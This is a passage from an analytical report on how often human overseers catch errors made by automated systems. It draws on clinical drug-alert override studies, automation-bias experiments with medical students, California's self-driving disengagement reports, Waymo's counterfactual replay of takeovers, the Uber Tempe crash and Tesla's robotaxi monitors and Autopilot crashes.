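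Whether such figures prove that clinicians ignore safety warnings, as people often claim, depends on how many of the warnings were correct. Suppose three clinics each receive 1,000 alerts and override 900. At clinics A and B, 100 of the alerts are correct, and at clinic C, 500 are.

| Clinic | Needless alerts overridden | Correct alerts overridden | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
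| A | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 100% |
| B | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| C | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 56% |

Clinic A's oversight is perfect. At clinic C, where 500 alerts are correct and clinicians override 900, they dismiss at least four-fifths of the warnings they should heed. At clinic B, clinicians dismiss nine alerts in ten without reading them. Yet a reviewer who examined only clinic B's overrides would approve 90 per cent of them, because 90 per cent of the alerts were needless.

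Most studies of whether overrides are appropriate have this weakness because they review only the alerts that clinicians dismissed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* is an exception, as it sampled both dismissed and accepted alerts for 20 frequently overridden alert types. It also found that many physicians who "accepted" an alert later prescribed the same thing anyway, so it counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

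### How reviewers judged the overrides

The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent across the 23 studies. The reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, checked each override against the patient's chart and a set of criteria. They accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", so an override could count as appropriate even when the software had correctly identified a risk.

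Clinicians can override two kinds of alert at similar rates but be right far more often about one than the other. In Nanji's data, as reported by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 77 per cent of allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers approved 92 per cent of the allergy overrides but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. If the reviewed cases were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and accepted 23. Even if they were right to accept all 23, they heeded just under four-fifths of the allergy alerts they should have heeded. By the same calculation, they wrongly overrode about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts and accepted 22, so they heeded at most a quarter of the kidney alerts they should have heeded.

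Kidney alerts are not this useful in every system. In a set of intensive care units in the same review, clinicians overrode 97 per cent of them, and reviewers approved 87.5 per cent of the overrides they examined.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on the reviewers' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60 per cent, and reviewers judged 68 per cent of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. Nanji's study covers the same three years and has almost the same override rate for interaction alerts, but Poly and colleagues put its share of appropriate overrides at 12 per cent. Sampling may explain part of the gap, since the 496 cases came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most. But a difference this large suggests that the two teams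 defined "appropriate" differently. Two reviewers on the same team usually agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied their own criteria consistently.

Five of the 23 studies also measured harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides, though harm was rare in absolute terms. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The review found that the vast majority of overrides were appropriate and identified seven adverse drug events.

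### Dangerous orders without a warning

Override logs do not record warnings that the software failed to give. To count those, American hospitals use a test run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organisation. Staff enter invented patients into the hospital's own system, order medicines that would harm them and record whether a warning appears. Almost all the orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died even though a pharmacist had reviewed the order.

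Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The average hospital's software flagged 53.9 per cent of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6 per cent in 2018. In 2018 it flagged 98 per cent of the allergy problems but only 33 per cent of the orders that were unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis.

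Much of the gap seems to come from how hospitals set up the software. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, ran a version of the same test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on. It flagged 94 per cent of the dangerous orders, while hospitals that used Medi-Span averaged 65.7 per cent in 2018. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation between hospitals.

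The 94 per cent score measures the dangerous orders flagged, not the needless alerts that would come with them, so it is not enough to conclude that hospitals should switch everything on. When a hospital turns rules off to spare its clinicians needless alerts, the software misses more dangerous orders. Whether that tradeoff is wise depends on how well clinicians notice a danger without a warning.

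### The Lyell experiments

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every patient's list included one medicine clearly unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

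In three scenarios the software flagged the unsafe medicine. In another three it missed the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. In the last three the alerts were off, and the students knew it. They could open a drug reference from the prescribing screen in all nine scenarios. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always double-check.

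| Software | Unsafe medicine prescribed (omission error) | Safe medicine left out (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts off | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

When the alerts were wrong, the students caught 22 per cent of the unsafe medicines that the software failed to flag and rejected 36 per cent of the needless warnings. They had caught 51 per cent of the unsafe medicines with the alerts off, so they did considerably worse with faulty software than with none. The paper describes such differences as, for example, "28.7% more" errors, but the figures are percentage points.

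Part of the explanation is that the students looked things up less often. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), by the same group, analysed the computer logs from the scenarios without interruptions. Students opened the reference page for the unsafe medicine 47 per cent of the time with the alerts off, but only 15 per cent of the time with incorrect alerts. Of those who opened it, 46 per cent (17 of 37) still prescribed the medicine, compared with 83 per cent of those who did not open it. The students who checked may have been more careful anyway, so making everyone check might help less than these figures suggest.

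The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and experienced doctors might catch more. The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a missing warning, because each missing warning came with a false alert about another medicine. A student who has just dealt with one warning may assume the rest of the list is safe.

Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) reports that prescribers changed a correct decision to an incorrect one after computer advice in 5.2 per cent of cases. This is much lower than the Lyell percentages, but the two are not comparable because the 5.2 per cent is a share of all cases, while the Lyell percentages cover only cases in which the software was wrong.

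None of this means that hospitals would be safer without alerts. If software flags a share *p* of unsafe orders, and clinicians behave like the students, then:

unsafe orders missed = *p* × 8.3% + (1 − *p*) × 77.8%

When *p* is 0.41, this equals the 49.1 per cent that students missed with the alerts off. Software that flags more than about 41 per cent of unsafe orders therefore reduces the number missed. At the 2018 hospital average of 65.6 per cent, clinicians would miss about 32 per cent, and at Medi-Span's 94 per cent they would miss about 12 per cent. The calculation assumes that people miss the same share of unflagged errors however reliable the software is. This probably overstates the benefit of good software because, as Lyell and colleagues point out, highly accurate automation tends to increase automation bias. But the general direction of the result fits earlier reviews, cited in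 *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, which found that decision support reduces prescribing errors in hospitals.

### Whether workload or repetition explains the overrides

The students obeyed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, while working clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see. One difference is that the clinicians have seen thousands of alerts. The usual name for the result is alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two ideas. Clinicians may have too much information to sort through, or they may become used to an alert and stop responding to it.

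Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the two using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due, and 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts. The median clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders. Overall, clinicians accepted less than 1 per cent of the drug alerts.

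For each additional care reminder clinicians received per visit, their acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower in relative terms (for example, 14 per cent instead of 20). It was a further 10 per cent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. The often-quoted 30 per cent figure applies only to care reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

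The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against workload as the explanation, because an annual total is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was on a particular morning. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. Lyell's group tested interruptions and longer medication lists, and neither increased automation bias, but the participants were students who had no patients waiting. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* did mention time pressure and information overload, as well as irrelevant and badly timed alerts.

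Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians become less responsive to an alert as they get used to it. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination. Patients who came in late in the season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere.

Repetition is the better supported explanation for low acceptance rates, but it need not involve fatigue. Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert, the chance of overriding a repeat for the same patient that year was 99.9 per cent. If the first override was right, the later ones probably were too, so a clinician who sees many repeats will have a low acceptance rate without having become less careful. The researchers could not check which overrides were appropriate because there were more than a million alerts.

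### Machine-learned filters and language models

Even if clinicians dismiss alerts because most are needless, removing the needless ones by hand may not change much. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93 to 86 per cent after the hospital retired the irrelevant ones.

Machine learning may bring a larger cut in alerts. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies from January 2026, describes how Sheba Medical Center in Israel uses a system called MedAware. Compared with the hospital's older rules, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts, and these were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes.

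These figures are less reassuring if relevance means the share of alerts that are relevant. If the old rules produced 10,000 alerts, of which 1,000 were relevant, the new system would produce 100, of which 50 were relevant. Clinicians would see far fewer irrelevant alerts, but also 950 fewer relevant ones. If the eightfold figure is also per alert, total prescribing changes fell by about 92 per cent. If it is a total, the new system prompted many more changes than the old one. MedAware can also find problems that fixed rules miss. At two academic medical centres in Boston, it generated 10,668 alerts, 68 per cent of which the existing system would not have generated, and reviewers considered about 80 per cent of a sample clinically valid.

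*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns of another risk, that filters trained on clinicians' responses may perpetuate poor decisions. In Nanji's data, for example, clinicians overrode 78 per cent of kidney alerts, mostly wrongly. A filter trained on those responses could hide the alerts that clinicians most needed to see.

Some researchers do report whether a filter keeps the important warnings. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review from September 2026, describes HELIOT, a prototype that improved both precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (the share of real problems that it flags). But the patients were synthetic, so no clinician had the chance to catch what it missed. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a prospective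 study of machine-learned alerts, but it was single-arm, so it had no comparison group of clinicians working without them.

Research on language models has mostly tested how well they find errors by themselves. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, gave five models 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition and marked their answers against the official ones. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, came closer to measuring oversight. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* reports that they found a model and a human reviewer together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone. This joint rate includes errors the model found for the reviewer, so it cannot show how many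 of the model's misses the reviewer caught.

None of these results measures how many dangerous orders clinicians signed after a filter or model failed to warn them. The closest figure comes from the students in Lyell's study, who caught 22 per cent of the unsafe medicines that the faulty software had not flagged.

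## Test drivers in self-driving cars and California's disengagement reports

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a trained driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if something goes wrong. The driver may have only two or three seconds to act, whereas a clinician who doubts a prescription can stop and look the drug up. Engineers call a switch from automated to human driving a disengagement. California made companies count their disengagements for more than a decade, so its reports are an obvious place to look for an interception rate.

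### What companies had to report

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the testing permits, required annual disengagement reports from 2014. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For cars without a driver, it had to report any case where safety required someone to switch off the automated driving. Each report gave the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, the miles driven each month, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. Who initiated it matters here because a driver who takes over at the car's request has not necessarily noticed an error.

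The rule covered only tests on California's public roads. It excluded systems that a human has to supervise constantly, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which are below Level 3 on SAE International's automation scale. It also exempted services with a deployment permit, which companies need for commercial operation, so when a company moved its cars from testing into commercial service, their disengagements dropped out of the statistics.

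Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Nuro, one of the companies testing, supplies the self-driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi. It drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements in 2024 and 157,561 miles with 244 in 2025. Its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement to 646.

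Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compares Nuro's figure with about 19,000 miles for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox. The advocacy group, which is campaigning against Uber's proposal to limit its liability for crashes, treats the gap as evidence that Nuro's technology is unproven. The DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

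Even the comparison between Nuro's two years is hard to interpret. The increase is too large to be chance, but it doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse. Nuro was preparing to launch in San Francisco, so it may have been testing a new vehicle, driving on busier streets, or telling its drivers to take over sooner.

### Why miles per disengagement says little about the driver

The disengagement rate, like a hospital's override rate, depends on how many errors people catch, but also on how often the system errs and how often people step in needlessly.

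Suppose two drivers each test the same car for 100,000 miles, and each time the car makes 10 errors that would cause a crash if the driver didn't take over. The first driver catches 9 of them and takes over another 91 times as a precaution, for a total of 100 disengagements, or one per 1,000 miles. The second driver catches 4 and takes over 6 other times, for a total of 10 disengagements, or one per 10,000 miles. The second test looks ten times better by this measure, even though its driver missed six dangerous errors and the first driver missed one.

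The route can change the figure just as much. On an empty motorway, the same car might make one such error in 100,000 miles, and even the cautious driver would have less reason to take over.

Drivers often can't tell whether a takeover was necessary. Some of the Tesla owners interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), for example, took over from discomfort or distrust without knowing whether the car would have crashed. California's old rule asked companies to judge whether safety had required the takeover, and they may have judged differently. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules that replaced it, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the old rule was narrower.

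### How Waymo replayed its drivers' takeovers

Counterfactual replay, which simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, can show which takeovers prevented harm. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) applied it to Waymo cars that drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in the Phoenix area of Arizona in 2019. The paper also covers 65,000 miles driven with nobody behind the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020.

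The replay begins at the moment of the takeover. Waymo's engineers give the driving software the car's recorded position, speed, acceleration and sensor data, then simulate what the car would have done over the next few seconds. They use the software version that was in the car at the time, because the incident may have led to improvements in newer versions. Then they check whether the simulated path overlaps the recorded paths of other road users.

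An overlap does not necessarily mean a collision, because the other road users were reacting to the operator's driving. Suppose the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and keeps going. In the replay the software continues to slow, and the car behind, whose driver had no reason to brake, runs into it. The engineers therefore replace the following car's recorded path with a model of how people respond when the vehicle ahead brakes, including reaction time and how hard they can brake or swerve. If the two vehicles still touch, the engineers count a contact and estimate how severe it would have been.

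Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts with vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists, however minor. In the simulated replay, another 27 would have happened if the operator had not taken over. In two of the 20 real contacts, the operator took over before the impact, and the replay predicted a moderately more severe impact without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues count these two as simulated, so their published totals are 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Of the 18, one happened in driverless mode and 17 with an operator aboard.

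If every simulated contact is a catch and every actual contact is a miss, then:

interception rate = 29 ÷ (29 + 17) = 63%

This counts the two softened impacts as catches, although the cars did collide. If they count as misses, operators prevented 27 contacts and failed to prevent 19:

interception rate = 27 ÷ (27 + 19) = 59%

With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 73 per cent.

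### What the 59 per cent leaves out

Both rates are misleading because many of the "misses" were not errors the operator could have corrected. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while it was waiting at a junction or slowing for traffic. An operator in a stopped car can do little to prevent that. One of the 14 was the driverless contact, and without the other 13, operators prevented 27 of 33 contacts, or 82 per cent.

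However, most of the simulated contacts also began with someone else's mistake, such as failing to stop at a stop sign or cutting in. The Waymo car was changing lanes or turning across another vehicle's path in only six of the 29. Most of the rest were not AI errors if the software only has to obey the traffic rules. But if it has to avoid a collision whenever a good driver could, all 27 prevented contacts count as errors, because the operators did avoid them. The second standard seems more useful for judging an overseer whose job is to prevent crashes, and the 82 per cent figure is based on it.

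That figure could still be too high, because it leaves out errors that the operator let through but that happened to cause no contact, such as running a stop sign on an empty street.

The simulated contacts are also uncertain. Late one night, a vehicle in the wrong lane came towards a Waymo car, and the operator took over. In the replay, the software brakes to a complete stop and the other vehicle hits the car at 29 mph. Waymo's engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. If that driver would have swerved in time, the takeover did not prevent a collision. A replay may also miss a contact by assuming that another driver was paying attention when they were not. Waymo's model gives the other driver one response in each situation, and Schwall and colleagues suggest that a range of responses, each with a probability, might be better.

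Driverless miles can be used to check the replay. The replay implies that the cars would have had 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles without operators, or one per 133,000 miles. At that rate, the cars should have had about half a contact in 65,000 driverless miles, and they had one. A single contact is far too little data to test the prediction, but a company could test it properly by replaying its takeovers and then driving millions of miles without operators.

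Waymo selected operators with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. They did not have to navigate or steer, so they could give their full attention to the road and the software. Schwall and colleagues expect such operators to avoid collisions better than people driving normally.

### How few takeovers were interceptions

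The replay found no contact in more than 99.9 per cent of disengagements, so fewer than one in a thousand prevented or softened a contact. The 29 simulated contacts therefore imply more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles.

The other disengagements were not all false alarms, because Waymo's paper counts every switch to manual driving, and only a tiny fraction had anything to do with safety. In California in 2025, the company reported 174 disengagements under the state's narrower definition, or one per 19,234 miles. The minimum rate implied for Phoenix is about 90 times higher. The software, roads and years were different, but the definition probably explains much of the gap.

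The number of takeovers is therefore a very poor measure of how many crashes the operators prevented. If Waymo had published only its count of at least 29,000 disengagements and the 17 actual contacts that occurred with an operator aboard, an outsider might have concluded that operators caught more than 99.9 per cent of the car's dangerous errors.

Researchers still use replay, but more to test software than to test the people supervising it. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) places a simulated self-driving car in scenarios based on real crashes and classifies the result by how close the car comes to a collision. The simulation includes no human who could take over, so the method can find errors but cannot measure whether anyone would catch them.

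Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied safety drivers who supervised people rather than an AI. Twenty-five trainees in Las Vegas drove cars remotely, each with a safety driver in the car. Over 14,292 kilometres, the safety drivers made 183 interventions that the researchers attributed to a trainee's error, or one per 78 kilometres. Interventions became much less frequent over a trainee's first 400 kilometres. Hans and Adamy attribute this to learning, which is plausible, but safety drivers may also wait longer before intervening once they trust a trainee. The analysis includes only interventions that the researchers considered appropriate and doesn't count errors that the safety drivers missed, so it gives neither a false alarm rate nor an interception rate.

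### Why California dropped the reports

California adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reporting. The DMV said it was ending the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies and others who commented on the draft had argued that counting routine deactivations was burdensome and distracted from real safety problems.

Waymo's result supports the DMV's criticism, since fewer than one disengagement in a thousand averted a contact, which makes the count a poor measure of danger. But the reports did have some value. In 2018, John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog told Automotive Testing Technology International that crash and disengagement reports let the public see the state of the technology. The DMV could also have kept the disengagement reports and asked companies to add what their replays predicted, since Waymo, at least, was already analysing each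 disengagement.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the annual report with several others, most of them monthly.

| New report | What companies record | Use for judging the human |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Each time a test driver takes over because of a malfunction, with the time, place and cause | Some interceptions, but not who noticed the problem |
| Hard braking | Sudden braking by the software on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Dangerous moments, but not whether a driver was ready to act |
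| Immobilised vehicles | Driverless cars that get stuck and need a person to move them | How long a recovery takes |
| Collisions | The full crash report that federal rules require | Some of the errors that the driver missed |
| Distance | Miles driven in autonomous mode | The number of miles for a rate, but not the number of errors |

TÜV Rheinland's *USA* also gives 28 April as the date the rules took effect. Most of the new reporting duties began 120 days later, in late August.

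One improvement in the system failure report is that it leaves out precautionary takeovers, so a cautious driver no longer makes a car look worse. Companies must also report a failure even if their own simulations predict that the car would not have crashed without the takeover.

The new report may miss some of the errors that test drivers are there to catch, because a failure here means a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, including cases where its performance is degraded. A car whose sensors all work may still misjudge a cyclist's speed, and a company might not classify this as a malfunction. The new report also has no field for who initiated the takeover. Under the old rule, a reader could separate the cases where the driver acted first from those where the car asked for help.

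Neither rule shows how often drivers fail to act. Companies report only failures that a driver responded to, so a failure that the driver misses and that causes no collision does not appear in the failure report. Hard braking data may record some of these failures, but only if the software braked.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed what both the car and the operator were doing, so the crash is unusually well documented for an oversight failure. It happened outside California, so it would not have appeared in the state's disengagement reports.

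The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It kept tracking her but did not classify her as a risk. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reports that the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off while Uber's system was driving. This left the operator as the main protection against a software error.

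The operator was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB found that she looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. At 39 mph, the car travels about 35 centimetres in that time. Some of the conditions for an interception were met, since the danger was visible and the operator had a steering wheel and brakes, but she noticed the danger too late to prevent the impact.

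According to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*, an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and avoid her. The same report says the operator looked away from the road for 34 per cent of the trip, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The drive lasted about 19 minutes, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). If dangers arose at random, about a third would have begun while she was looking away, although she might have looked back in time for some of them.

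The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Green objects to this emphasis in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without incident.

One crash is not enough evidence to tell whether such a loss is inevitable, and Waymo's operators, working under stricter supervision, prevented many contacts. But Green's objection affects what interception rate to expect. If the operator was an exception, removing careless drivers would mostly solve the problem, but if long uneventful drives make most people stop watching, an organisation should expect a low interception rate from any operator.

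### Tesla's safety monitors

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor aboard. Tesla reported 14 crashes in the first eight months to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). It began removing the monitors in January 2026. In November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data, 19 with monitors aboard and 24 without.

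California's reports included takeovers but not the errors that drivers missed, so they cannot be used to calculate an interception rate. The rate cannot be calculated for Tesla's monitors either, because crashes are public but Tesla does not publish how often the monitors intervened.

Not all of the 19 crashes were misses by the monitors. Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of the crashes, then released them in May 2026. They showed that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes by running into the back or side of the Tesla, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Other crashes look more like failures of oversight. In September 2025, a robotaxi turned into a car park entrance in Austin and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. Electrek reported that a monitor was present in all 17 incidents between July 2025 and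 March 2026, so this car had one.

Comparing crashes per mile with and without monitors might show how many crashes the monitors prevented. The driverless cars had 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one per 80,000 miles. Even with a mileage figure for the monitored cars, the comparison would be rough, because the driverless cars operated later and partly in other cities.

In two of the crashes with a monitor aboard, a remote operator was driving the car. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward and the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. At least in the first case, the software had only stopped the car, and the remote operator's attempt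 to correct this caused the crash.

Three more cars crashed under remote control in 2026, hitting a tree stump in Houston, a parked SUV in Dallas and a dumpster in Austin, all at about 2 mph or less. Waymo avoids this risk by having its remote staff advise the software instead of driving the car. It told a US senator in February 2026 that it had not used remote driving and that the software can reject the advice.

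Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Takeovers that end safely do not produce crash reports, and Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators take over, so the five reported crashes could have come from ten takeovers or ten thousand.

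## Drivers supervising partly automated cars

Many car owners now do much the same job as a test driver, but without training or supervision. Their cars have partial automation, or Level 2 on SAE International's scale, which means the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system gets something wrong. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, as is Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads.

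A Level 2 system can miss a hazard without malfunctioning. Under the SAE standard, these systems are expected to recognise and respond to only some objects and events, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The driver has to catch the rest, often with no warning. In the United States, 54 per cent of model-year 2023 cars from nine large manufacturers could keep themselves centred in a lane, which amounts to Level 2 when combined with adaptive cruise control.

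### The Autopilot investigation

Before closing its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

The investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

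| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 70 mph covers more than 150 metres in that time. The cars' logs recorded what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of these, the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

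These drivers failed to intercept an error, and for most of them lack of time was not the reason. But the 82 per cent does not measure how often Autopilot drivers miss errors, because the investigators started from crashes. A driver who saw the lorry and braked in time would not have been in their files. The detailed part of the review covered 143 frontal crashes, which is how many there would be if drivers had caught half of 286 dangerous failures or 99.9 per cent of 143,000.

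Even the record of crashes is incomplete. Tesla mostly learns of a crash automatically when an airbag or a similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes.

Another 111 crashes seem to have begun when the driver turned the wheel far enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently without realising it. The cruise control kept the car moving, and the car drifted out of its lane. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the crash came less than five seconds after the override. Each of these overrides would count as an intervention in an override rate.

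### What drivers take over for

Naturalistic driving studies record people on ordinary trips, so they include the successful takeovers that crash investigations leave out. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off, with video of the road and data on the driver's steering and braking.

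| What was happening | Takeovers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light, sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes, merging or leaving the road | 2,581 | 16% |
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 | 2% |

About 60 per cent of the takeovers were for turns, lane changes and stops, many of which the driver would have planned anyway. The shares are approximate, because when team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals only 79 per cent of the time.

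Wang and Zhou also screened 5,781 takeovers for signs of danger and classed 749 (13 per cent) as safety-critical. A takeover qualified if, for example, the car came within two seconds of a collision or braked very hard. However, four of the nine criteria picked out the most extreme 2 per cent of cases on some measure, such as how fast the driver turned the wheel, so they would have labelled some takeovers "critical" even if all the drivers had been very safe.

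In 323 of the 749 cases, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible in the video, but the car's recorded signals omitted it, showed it late or did not match the video. These 97 are the clearest candidates for AI errors that drivers caught, although the car might have braked by itself a moment later. Waymo's replay method could test that, but Wang and Zhou did not use it.

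Some takeovers probably reflect a difference in driving style between driver and car. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted. They may take over when the car brakes later than they would, even if it would have stopped in time.

The recordings come from 2,585 drives, with about six takeovers per drive. This average is a poor measure of how often drivers take over, because the dataset gives no mileage and excludes drives without a takeover. The drivers are also unusual in that many contributed recordings from openpilot, an open-source driving system that enthusiasts install in their own cars, and enthusiasts may watch the system more closely than a typical owner does.

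A takeover does not always end the danger. In 2,031 cases the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over, and in 78.5 per cent of these the margin became smaller in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

The Autopilot investigation counted mostly errors that drivers missed, and Wang and Zhou counted takeovers. The two counts can't be combined into an interception rate, because they cover different cars, drivers and years, and nobody knows how many miles either covers. To measure a rate, researchers have to cause failures deliberately and count both the catches and the misses.

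### Looking at the hazard without acting

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) describes three test-track experiments conducted with Volvo, with 106 drivers in all. Each driver supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the driver had to avoid because the automation did not.

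The published crash figure covers 76 of the drivers, of whom 21 crashed and 55 did not. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) gives the same split. The interception rate was therefore 72 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 61 to 82 per cent).

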